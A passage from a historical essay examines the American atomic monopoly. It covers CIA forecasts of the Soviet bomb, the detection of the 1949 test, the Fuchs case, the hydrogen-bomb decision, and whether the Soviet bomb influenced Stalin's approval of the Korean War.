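Trachtenberg (1991) argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* that American officials took preventive war more seriously between 1949 and 1954 than earlier accounts had recognised. The asset was the American nuclear lead, which officials expected to lose as the Soviet stockpile grew. Historians had long regarded preventive war as a fringe idea, but *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel 1990) also treated it as a serious question in American policy, over the longer period from 1945 to 1955. Gentile found the idea in military planning before 1950, though often in cryptic language, since few officers wanted to say openly that the United States should strike first.

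These findings are compatible with Brodie's judgement that preventive war was a "live issue" before 1950, but only for "a very small but earnest minority". That minority included generals and a navy secretary, so it could still matter, but starting a war required a decision by the president. Neither Gentile's study nor the record of the people who spoke out shows Truman considering an attack to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Russell and Churchill held no office. Ofstie and Anderson could only recommend, and Anderson lost his post for doing so in public. The closest thing to a formal proposal during the monopoly was the Bikini report, which proposed new rules on when to strike but did not propose a war.

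The clearest sign of presidential interest in preventive war came in September 1953, four years after the monopoly ended. By then, both the fear of Soviet weapons and the damage they could do in retaliation had grown. A month after a Soviet thermonuclear test, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He suggested that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose. He did not pursue the idea, and by early 1955 his administration's written policy ruled out preventive war.

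## How did Washington learn that the monopoly had ended, and how did it respond?

Anyone who wanted to use the American monopoly before it ended had to know roughly when it would end. The date in the official American forecast was almost four years too late.

CIA analysts made their first estimate on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on Soviet weapons. They thought the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that their regular reviews of the question only moved them towards the later date. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

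Other forecasts varied far more than the official ones. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects predictions by generals, scientists and politicians, and the table lists some of them beside the official forecasts that Steury reports.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
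| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years, so about 1951 |
| CIA | December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
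| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 and August 1949 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Gordin noticed that people who knew more American secrets tended to expect a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories and how much of the world's uranium he controlled, and he doubted that a ruined country could do the same. He did not account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of everything else. Many physicists gave earlier dates because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Gordin thinks these physicists were partly lucky, since the industrial problems Groves had pointed to did delay the Soviet project more than the physics did.

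None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. The British committee, Szilard, and Bethe and Seitz all expected a bomb in about 1951, which is close to when the Soviet Union would probably have had one without spies, so they may have been nearly right about a project that received no stolen designs. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 was probably too late even for such a project.

### How the CIA got the date wrong

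The CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow the Soviet project through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on the subject, and according to Gordin the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore tried to estimate Soviet capabilities from things they thought they could measure.

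The most important of these was uranium. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate in June 1947 that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Urals. They also expected Western control of foreign ore and export controls on equipment to slow the project.

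The analysts based their timetable on the Manhattan Project, in which the Trinity test came 31 months after the first American reactor started in December 1942. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at most a small reactor of the same kind. They added 31 months and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for the date of a Soviet bomb.

This calculation came within five months of the right answer, although Steury says American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. It would have come closer if the analysts had known that Kurchatov's experimental reactor had started on 25 December 1946. The Soviet test came 978 days later, only three weeks longer than the Americans had needed. The match was partly luck, because stolen designs sped up the Soviet project while a uranium shortage slowed it down. But the analysts had a usable method, and they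 set its answer aside as a worst case because they were sure the Soviet Union lacked uranium.

Some of the evidence against that belief came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can turn uranium compounds into metal, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. Each uranium atom takes two calcium atoms, which together weigh about a third as much, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory yield nearly 90 tons of uranium. The analysts put the practical figure at up to 60 tons a month.

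They wrote that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so two such reactors could have made enough plutonium for a bomb about every twelve days.

But 60 tons a month would have used up all the uranium in the CIA's estimate in less than four years, so either the estimate was too low or the calcium evidence was misleading. The analysts kept the estimate and concluded that the Soviets could not support a project of that size and that it was going badly.

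The analysts were right that there was no such output yet. Even in late 1949, Soviet plants took about eight weeks to make enough plutonium for one bomb. But the analysts mistakenly kept trusting the old surveys as the evidence from the calcium grew stronger. A source at Bitterfeld supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Riehl's uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The CIA tested samples and found them suitable for making uranium. Yet that December the analysts moved their forecast for the first Soviet bomb to a later date. In the summer of 1948 they told Truman that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they had thought, and they raised their estimate of how many bombs it could build, but they did not bring forward the date of the first one.

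A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that estimates of Soviet uranium had rested "entirely on geologic reasoning". Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training distrusted reports from informers. The analysts also had other worries, especially Berlin, and none of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with the Soviet bomb. Even after the test, they thought espionage had not helped the Soviet Union, and Steury found that they still thought so in July 1950, when Fuchs was already in prison.

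The CIA's mistaken forecast made it much harder to plan for the end of the monopoly. In July 1948 a reader of the forecast would have expected the monopoly to last at least two more years and probably five, but it lasted only fourteen more months. Someone who favoured preventive war but wanted more than fifty bombs first would naturally have waited. The forecast also made it easier to keep the military budget small. It probably did not decide whether there would be a war, since Truman had good reasons to avoid one whenever the monopoly ended.

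### Radioactive dust

American leaders learned of the Soviet test from radioactive debris in the air. An atomic explosion produces fission products, the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. The US Air Force was already flying regular patrols with paper filters to catch them. On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska brought back an unusually radioactive filter, and later flights collected more debris.

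Scientists can date such an explosion because fission products decay at different rates. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms in about 2.75 days, and barium-140 in about 12.8 days. After 11 days, a sixteenth of the molybdenum and more than half of the barium remain, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to about a ninth of its starting value. If several pairs of fission products give the same date, they all formed at the same moment, as they would in a bomb. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, so a leak from one would give conflicting dates.

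An expert panel concluded that the samples were consistent with an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union in late August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war and headed the panel, later testified that the debris had also provided considerable evidence of the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990).

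General Hoyt Vandenberg told Truman about the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September at the urging of the Joint Chiefs. Gordin says the Soviets were astonished that the Americans had found out. The Soviets had reason to keep quiet, because they had no stockpile yet and feared that news of the test might provoke an attack. Without the patrols, American leaders could have kept planning as if Moscow had no bomb, and might have risked retaliation they did not expect.

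### How the codebreakers found Fuchs

American investigators identified Fuchs as a probable Soviet spy in the same month as Truman's announcement. The timing was largely a coincidence, because the Venona project's codebreakers had been working on wartime Soviet cables for years.

Soviet clerks enciphered a message in two steps. They replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad. If they used each page of the pad only once, nobody could break the result without a copy of it. But in early 1942 the Soviet office that produced the pads printed thousands of pages twice. When two messages, m₁ and m₂, used the same page of random numbers k, a codebreaker could subtract one enciphered message from the other:

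(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.

The random numbers cancel out. The difference still does not reveal either message, but the codebreakers could test it against common phrases and gradually rebuild the codebook.

In 1949 the codebreakers read parts of a 1944 Soviet cable from New York about a secret report on gaseous diffusion. Robert Lamphere, an FBI agent working with them, looked for the original report and found that Klaus Fuchs had written it. This made Fuchs a suspect, but someone else could have passed the report on. The FBI told the British security service, MI5. Neither country wanted to reveal in court that it was reading Soviet cables, so MI5 needed a confession. After several conversations with an MI5 interrogator, Fuchs confessed in late January 1950 and signed a statement on 27 January. British police arrested him on 2 February.

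### The first spy scandal

Atomic espionage had become public before Fuchs's case. On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with more than a hundred documents, which led investigators to Nunn May. Western governments therefore knew about Soviet atomic spying from the month after Hiroshima, but they kept the defection secret until an American broadcaster reported it in February 1946. Canadian police then began detaining suspects, and British police arrested Nunn May in March.

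The scandal came while Congress was debating how to control atomic energy at home. An early version of Senator Brien McMahon's bill encouraged a wide exchange of scientific information. Senators rewrote that part to stress secrecy and added the death penalty for the most serious espionage. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had supplied some of the bomb's scientists. Nunn May's case strengthened the argument for secrecy. Many members of Congress also did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue their countries' atomic partnership after the war.

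The new law did not keep Fuchs out of the United States. He had returned to Britain in June 1946 but came back in 1947 for talks at the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a note by Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State from 1949, published by the Truman Library (1950). A Defense Department official had told Acheson about the visit and said that the commission had bypassed normal security checks and not told the FBI.

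Fuchs's arrest in 1950 did further damage by setting back talks between Britain and the United States on a return to closer atomic cooperation. The talks ended without an agreement.

It is harder to show that espionage ruined the chance of international control. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and inspect the rest, and the great powers could not veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. Soviet negotiators wanted governments to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before agreeing on controls. At the end of the year ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

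The arrests gave Americans another reason to demand strict inspection and made any concession look naive. But the plan would probably have failed even without the arrests, because it required Stalin to open his country to inspectors and give up his own project while the Americans still had bombs. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, months before the arrests, and the information his spies had already delivered made waiting for a treaty even less attractive.

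### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The early American scheme, called the Super, used deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as its fuel. Designers can't put too much fissile material in an atomic bomb, because it would become critical too soon. Deuterium has no critical mass, so in principle a hydrogen bomb can be as large as its designers want.

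The Soviet test turned the Super from a minor research subject into an urgent proposal. On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman's announcement, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged the others to make an intensive effort to build it. Others also campaigned for it, including Senator McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942. The commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, unanimously opposed it, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The commissioners voted three to two against it, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Acheson and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him.

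The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from building one. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman's three advisers recommended going ahead. He asked whether the Russians could do it, they nodded, and he said the United States had no choice.

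This was four days after Fuchs signed his statement, but Truman had already decided by 19 January, eight days before Fuchs signed, that the Joint Chiefs were right. Their argument depended on what Soviet scientists could do, and the test had just proved that those scientists could build an atomic bomb.

Truman's public announcement was modest. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His private instructions also covered the aircraft or other means of delivering the bomb, as Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

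In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the weapon. Hirsch and Mathews say the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this second directive. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, so Washington had to assume that Moscow knew everything the Americans had known then, and might have started earlier.

Much of what Fuchs had learned there was wrong. Within months of Truman's decision, mathematicians at Los Alamos found two faults in the design. An atomic bomb alone was not hot enough to ignite deuterium, and making the tritium needed to help ignite it would have cut plutonium production too much. For every kilogram of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, a reactor would make about 70 kilograms less plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than fusion supplied it.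 In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the solution, which was to use energy from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned.

Hirsch and Mathews overstate the case when they call Fuchs's hydrogen-bomb secrets "worse than worthless". They rely on Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos and wrote in 1952 that a Soviet project based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". But Russian records published after their article show that Fuchs handed over a later American scheme in March 1948 and that the Soviet government then expanded its own research. He had not given Moscow a working design, but he had shown that the Americans were interested in a hydrogen bomb.

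Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested that the United States could avoid the race by inviting other countries to promise not to develop the weapon. The promise would not require inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because a hydrogen bomb test could be detected from abroad, as the Soviet atomic test had just been. It therefore avoided the Soviet objection to inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The essay in The New York Review of Books regards this as a great missed opportunity, though it also defends Truman's choice given the options his advisers presented. Nobody put the proposal to Stalin, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted it. The Charlotte News (1950) reported that in early February 1950 Acheson ruled out any new approach to Moscow on atomic control, saying that four years of trying had failed.

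### Rearmament before and after Korea

Truman's decision of 31 January also led to the policy paper NSC-68. He told Acheson and Johnson to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability" and its possible hydrogen bomb, according to the terms of reference printed in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. This review, too, was mainly a response to the Soviet test. The council had already ordered a broader review on 5 January, before Fuchs confessed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

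NSC 68 rejected preventive war and recommended rearming instead. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. Once both countries could destroy each other's cities, it argued, the atomic bomb would be less likely to deter smaller attacks. It therefore called for the United States and its allies to build much larger armies, navies and air forces, as well as more atomic weapons. The paper contained no budget, but its supporters had in mind roughly three times what Truman was spending on defense.

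Truman received the paper in April and did not adopt its programme. Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* reports that in May he sent Congress the lowest military budget proposed since 1945 and asked Johnson whether he could cut another half billion dollars. Neither the Soviet bomb nor the exposure of Fuchs had persuaded Truman to pay for a larger army.

The atomic programme was a partial exception. In May the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build two new reactors to make tritium without giving up plutonium at Hanford, according to a history in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. It needed them because of Truman's January decision. But Truman made the big request for money only after North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. On 7 July he asked Congress for $260 million for atomic plants, in a message published by the Truman Library (1950),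 and he signed the money into law in September.

The rest of the military expanded far more. Ojserkis dates the main decisions to the period between 25 June and 19 September 1950, and says the military budget nearly tripled in two years. Most of the increase was not for the fighting in Korea. Truman and his advisers thought Stalin had shown that he would let an ally start a war, and they worried about what the Soviet army might do in Central Europe.

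Truman later told Congress that he would have asked for a budget increase even without the invasion, though a smaller one. That is hard to believe, because he was trying to cut spending until the day the war began. In January 1953 he told a journalist something different: that Stalin's permission for the invasion was "the greatest error he made in his whole career", and that without it the United States would have disarmed completely. That was an exaggeration, since he had already ordered the hydrogen bomb, but he was probably right that the army got its funding because of the invasion.

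## Did the Soviet bomb lead Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea?

In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Stalin gave permission for the invasion, a decision Truman called his greatest error. In April, Stalin mentioned the bomb to the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, as one reason the United States might stay out of a Korean war. If the bomb did influence Stalin, it did so when the Soviet Union had only a handful of weapons and the United States had several hundred.

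### Soviet and American bombs in June 1950

At their late-1949 production rate, Soviet plants would have made enough plutonium for about five bombs by the day of the invasion. The United States had about sixty times as many bombs, by the US Department of Energy's count. The gap then narrowed. According to *RDS 1*, an online encyclopedia article, the Soviet Union stockpiled 29 bombs of its first type between 1949 and 1951, which was still less than a tenth of the American total for 1951.

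The Soviet Union was also far behind in its ability to deliver atomic bombs. RDS-1 had exploded on a tower, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, and Soviet crews did not drop a test bomb from an aircraft until October 1951. The threat to American allies might still have made Washington more careful, but Stalin could not have expected to win an atomic war.

### Forty-eight requests

The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945, when they took it over from Japan. By late 1948 each half had its own government, and both governments were talking of taking the other half by force. Kim Il Sung asked Stalin at least 48 times for permission to attack, according to *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim Donggil, 2011). Kim Donggil, a historian, uses this figure to argue against writers such as Bruce Cumings, who see the war as purely Korean. Kim Il Sung wanted the war, but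 he waited for Stalin to agree. His army also depended on Soviet arms, loans and experts (Wilson Center, *Preparing for War*).

Stalin refused to approve an invasion when Kim Il Sung visited Moscow in March 1949. *Should We Fear This?*, by the historian Kathryn Weathersby (2002), quotes a record of the conversation. Stalin said that the North's army was not clearly stronger than the South's and that the American troops still in the South would fight. He added that the Americans would have even more reason to intervene if the North broke the agreement on the 38th parallel. He advised Kim to wait until the South attacked and then strike back.

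The American troops left in June. Kim Il Sung asked again in August, and in early September he proposed a smaller operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula, a piece of South Korean territory on the west coast. Stalin asked his embassy for more information. On 24 September the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, turned the plan down. It thought that even a limited attack would start a full war, for which the North was not ready, and that a long war would give the Americans an excuse to intervene. In an earlier draft of the reply, two ministers wrote that the Americans "will certainly move their troops into South Korea".

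This refusal came 26 days after the Soviet test and one day after Truman announced it, so testing a bomb was clearly not enough to change Stalin's mind. But the refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because until Truman spoke, Moscow had believed the test was secret, and a secret bomb cannot deter anyone. The test had also used up the only Soviet bomb.

Stalin's conduct later in the autumn is better evidence. The Americans now knew about the Soviet bomb, and by 1 November the Soviets had enough plutonium for another. Yet on 30 October Stalin rebuked Terentii Shtykov, his ambassador in North Korea, for allowing attacks along the border that could "induce the adversary to launch a big war". On 16 December Mao Zedong told Stalin in Moscow that China needed three to five years of peace, and according to Kim Donggil, Stalin agreed.

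### How Stalin gave his approval

On 19 January 1950 Shtykov passed on another request from Kim Il Sung. Stalin replied on 30 January that he was "ready to help him in this matter" and would see him in Moscow. In early February he ordered Kim Il Sung to keep the matter secret, even from the Chinese, although Mao was still in Moscow. Stalin also began to strengthen the North Korean army by letting Kim Il Sung spend a loan intended for 1951 a year early and sending a Soviet general to take over as chief military adviser.

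Kim Il Sung and his foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, were in Moscow from 30 March to 25 April. Stalin approved their plan on condition that Mao agreed. He repeated this condition to Mao on 14 May, writing that the decision would have to wait if the Chinese disagreed. Mao consented when he met Kim in Beijing that week. He warned that the Americans might intervene but promised to send Chinese troops if they did. In Weathersby's view, Mao could hardly have refused, because his new government badly needed the alliance it had just made with the Soviet Union.

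In *Cable Nos. 408-410, Shtykov to Vyshinsky (for the Politburo)*, sent at the end of May, Shtykov (1950) reported that seven of the ten North Korean divisions were ready to attack. Kim Il Sung wanted to start in late June, before the July rains and before the South discovered his plans. Shtykov's two Soviet generals preferred July but accepted the earlier date. A handwritten note on the cable records Moscow's approval.

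### What Stalin said about the bomb

The main evidence for the bomb's influence is a Soviet summary of the April talks. According to the summary, Stalin told Kim Il Sung that the international situation had changed enough to allow a more active policy in Korea. He began with the communist victory in China, saying that China now had troops to spare for Korea and that the Americans had not dared to fight the new Chinese government. He then said China's new treaty with the Soviet Union would make the Americans even more hesitant. He added that information from the United States confirmed that the prevailing mood there was "not to interfere".

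Stalin brought up the bomb only after this. He said that this American mood "is reinforced by the fact that the USSR now has the atomic bomb", and in the same sentence he mentioned the stronger Soviet position in Pyongyang. He immediately added that they had to weigh the arguments again, starting with whether the Americans would intervene. He was not claiming that the Soviet Union could now fight the United States.

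Kim Il Sung assured Stalin that the Americans would not intervene, because they would not risk a big war while the Soviet Union and China stood behind Korea. He added that the North would win in three days anyway. Pak predicted that 200,000 party members would lead an uprising in the South. Stalin told them to prepare thoroughly and not to expect Soviet troops, especially if the Americans did intervene.

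The summary is probably genuine, but it isn't a transcript. Officials in the International Department of the party's Central Committee prepared it, so the choice and order of the points may be partly theirs. Weathersby took the text from a then unpublished manuscript by the Russian scholars Evgenii Bajanov and Natalia Bajanova, who had quoted it from the Presidential Archive in Moscow. She gives no file number for the summary, although she gives one for many other documents from the same archive. In an earlier article, *New Russian Documents on the Korean War*, she had regretted that records of the April meeting were unavailable.

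Two other documents support parts of the summary, but neither confirms the sentence about the bomb. In his May 1950 telegram, Stalin told Mao that a "changed international situation" had made the attack possible, though he did not say what had changed. Shtykov's cable, from a collection in the Library of Congress, confirms that most of the weapons Kim Il Sung had asked for in Moscow had arrived.

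Stalin also had a reason to sound confident with Kim Il Sung, a client whose war he had already agreed to support. But he kept raising the danger of American intervention, so he was not only trying to encourage Kim.

### What changed between December and January?

One way to test the possible causes is to see which were already in place when Stalin was still refusing to approve the invasion. NSC-48, in the last column, was a secret American policy paper that left Korea outside the area the United States was committed to defend.

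| Date | Stalin's position | American troops had left | Soviet bomb tested | Communists governed China | New treaty with China | NSC-48 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | Against an attack | No | No | No | No | No |
| 24 September 1949 | Against | Yes | Yes | A week later | No | No |
| 30 October 1949 | Against | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 16 December 1949 | Agreed with Mao on the need for peace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | No |
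| 30 January 1950 | In favour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed in principle | Yes |

By mid-December the American troops had left, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the communists governed China, but even together these changes had not made Stalin want a war. The number of Soviet bombs can't explain his change of mind either, because by Holloway's dates the Soviet Union had plutonium for one bomb in mid-December and for two in late January.

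This comparison helps explain why Stalin decided when he did, but it cannot show that the older changes were unimportant, since they may have made the decision possible. The American withdrawal, for example, probably mattered a great deal, because an attack in March 1949 would have run into American soldiers. At first, though, the withdrawal alarmed Stalin, who thought the Americans were leaving so that the South could invade. In fact, the commander of the American advisers in Seoul had warned the South Koreans that the United States would withdraw its advisers and cut off aid if they attacked. Stalin became more willing to consider an attack only when the South did not invade.

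The North Korean army also grew stronger as Korean veterans of the Chinese civil war came home and Soviet weapons arrived for new divisions. This met one of the objections Stalin had made in March 1949. But the veterans' return doesn't show that Mao was preparing an invasion. In *Roundtable XIV 35* (Roy, Matray and colleagues, 2013), James Matray reviews a book by the Chinese historian Shen Zhihua, who found that the soldiers had been returning since July 1949 because they wanted to go home and the civil war was ending. Some still carried Japanese and American weapons, which suggests that nobody had equipped them for a new campaign.

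### What did Stalin know about American policy?

Weathersby thinks the "information coming from the United States" mattered most to Stalin, and that the phrase probably referred to NSC-48. This paper, which the American government adopted in late December 1949, committed the United States to defend Japan and the Philippines but not the Asian mainland. In Weathersby's view, this would explain why Stalin became bolder across East Asia in January. He agreed to the treaty he had refused Mao in December, recognised Ho Chi Minh's communist government in Vietnam and told the Japanese communists to be more aggressive.

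The dates fit well, but Weathersby says she cannot be certain what information Stalin meant. She suggests that he got it from Donald Maclean, one of the Cambridge Five, whom she places in Washington, but Maclean had left in 1948 and was working in Cairo. Kim Philby, another of the five, arrived in Washington in autumn 1949, so Stalin could have had another source there, but Weathersby cites no document showing that anyone sent him NSC-48. The treaty also has another explanation. Kim Donggil points out that Mao had threatened to cut short his visit and that Britain was about to recognise his government, which gave Stalin a reason to keep Mao friendly.

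Stalin might also have formed his view of American policy from public statements. On 12 January 1950 Acheson described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out Korea and Taiwan. Many people later blamed this speech for the war, but Matray calls that a myth and says there is not "a single document to prove its veracity". The Soviet records that Kim Donggil cites also count against it. When Mao met Stalin's ministers on 17 January, he called the speech a smokescreen for an American occupation of Taiwan, while the Soviet side saw it as an attempt to turn China against Moscow.

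Kim Donggil presents this as an argument against Weathersby, but it barely weakens her theory. She relies on a secret policy paper, and Stalin could have distrusted a public speech while believing a stolen document. The weakness in her theory is that nobody has found evidence that he received the paper.

### Ports in Manchuria

Shen's *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War* explains Stalin's decision without relying on the bomb or American weakness. A 1945 treaty with China's previous government gave the Soviet Union the use of a railway across Manchuria and a naval base at its end, Lüshun (Port Arthur). Mao wanted both back. On 28 January 1950 Stalin accepted in principle a Chinese proposal to return them within three years, but added that the Soviet Union could use them if there was a war in Asia. Two days later he told Kim Il Sung that he would help.

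Shen thinks Stalin expected to gain from the war whether North Korea won or lost. If North Korea won, the Soviet Union could use South Korean ports such as Pusan and Inchon. If North Korea lost, China would have American troops on its border and would ask the Soviet forces to stay in Lüshun. China did ask for this in August 1952.

So far, the theory rests mainly on the striking timing. Sergey Radchenko, another reviewer in Roy and colleagues, thinks Shen makes a strong case but finds no "smoking guns", only logic and inference. Kim Donggil adds that the Soviet Union did not badly need Lüshun. Icebreakers kept its own Pacific port at Vladivostok open in winter, and North Korea had plenty of ice-free harbours. The theory is also hard to test, because no outcome of the war could count against it. In the abstract of another article, *Safeguarding the Soviet Union’s Strategic Interests in Far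 East*, Shen argues that war would have served Stalin's purpose whatever the outcome.

### Did Stalin want the Americans to intervene?

Kim Donggil thinks Stalin expected American intervention and partly hoped for it. In his account, Stalin had learned from the treaty talks that Mao would not simply do as Moscow wished, and he feared that the United States might win Mao over. A war near China's border would set China and the United States against each other, make Mao depend on Soviet help and draw American forces away from Europe. Kim concludes that neither the Soviet bomb nor the communist victory in China led Stalin to approve the war.

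His main evidence is a letter Stalin sent to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia, on 27 August 1950. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* prints it in full. Gottwald had asked why the Soviet delegate had stayed away from the United Nations Security Council, since his absence let the Council vote for intervention in Korea. Stalin replied that one aim had been to give the Americans "a free hand" to commit more foolishness. He was pleased that the war was distracting the United States from Europe, and said a war with China would leave it unable to fight a third world war in the near future.

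The historian William Stueck reads the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally. Stalin had kept his delegate away against the advice of his top aides, so he had to defend the decision. Kim Donggil, who comments on the letter alongside Stueck, replies that Stalin had little need to justify himself because the North Koreans were still winning in August. But Gottwald had just questioned the boycott, and that gave Stalin enough reason to justify it.

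Stalin's instructions before the invasion fit Stueck's reading better. In April he approved of starting the fighting at Ongjin because it would help disguise who had begun the war. He also demanded a victory too quick for the Americans to respond. On 21 June, four days before the attack, he refused to let Soviet personnel sail on the ships carrying North Korean troops because this might give the United States "a pretext for interference". These orders would make little sense if he wanted the Americans to intervene, though he may well have seen advantages in their intervention once it had happened.

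### Would Stalin have approved the war without a bomb?

Stalin might not have approved the invasion without the bomb, because it was riskier than his blockade of Berlin in 1948. Since then, the United States had more than quintupled both its stock of atomic bombs and the number of aircraft able to carry them. Supporting an invasion was also more provocative than blocking roads and railways. Even a few Soviet bombs might have made him more willing to take the risk, because they gave the Americans a reason not to extend a Korean war to the Soviet Union.

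Yet Stalin did not act as if the bomb protected him. According to Weathersby, he pulled Soviet advisers back from the front just before the attack, which hurt the operation. On 1 July, after the Americans had entered the war, he sent Shtykov an anxious telegram asking whether the North Koreans were frightened. In October, North Korea was close to defeat and the Chinese at first refused to send troops. Stalin then ordered Kim Il Sung to evacuate the country, because he was willing to lose North Korea to avoid fighting the Americans openly.

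The Chinese changed their minds the next day. Soviet pilots began fighting American aircraft on 1 November, but in secret and near the Chinese border. Stalin forbade them to fly over enemy-held territory, in case the Americans captured a pilot and exposed the Soviet role. He also made the Soviet troops who were training the Chinese wear Chinese uniforms.

Stalin's plan for an American intervention had always depended on Chinese soldiers, which is a good reason to rank the communist victory in China above the bomb as a cause of his approval. Weathersby ranks them this way in *Stalin's Go-ahead*, an American RadioWorks interview about his reasons. Stalin also does not mention the bomb in his letter to Gottwald, though he assesses the world balance of power there. When he told Mao in October 1950 that they need not fear a war with the United States, he cited the strength of their alliance and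 the weakness of Japan and Western Europe, but not the bomb, at least in the passages that Weathersby reproduces. He may have kept quiet about the bomb partly for secrecy, or because he knew how few he had.

J. Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador to China who introduced the roundtable on Shen's book, judged that the Soviet bomb was "undoubtedly a factor" in Stalin's bolder policy but "by no means a principal reason". His judgment fits the evidence better than Kim Donggil's view that the bomb had little effect. Kim Donggil shows that it did not persuade Stalin in 1949, but it may still have helped to persuade him in 1950, after other things had changed. If the April summary is accurate, Stalin himself thought it helped.

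The bomb was probably not necessary for Stalin's approval. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin would never have approved the attack if the United States had made it clear that it would defend South Korea. If so, he needed a reason to think the Americans would stay out, and he had reasons besides the bomb. They had withdrawn their troops, had let the communists win in China and, if Weathersby is right, had left Korea outside their defence line. Without the bomb, he would also have had Mao's army in reserve. But nobody knows how close the decision was. Stalin worried about American intervention until the day of the attack, and if he thought the risk was only just acceptable, the bomb could have decided the matter by giving the Americans a small extra reason for caution.

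## Did the early end of the monopoly make the Cold War safer?

Other spies shared Hall's view that a second nuclear power would make war less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Greenglass testified that he had reasoned, "If the two great powers had the atomic bomb, they would offset each other." Nunn May called his spying "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". Both men were comparing a world with one nuclear power to a world with two, but the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without them, so the spies could only change when it got one.

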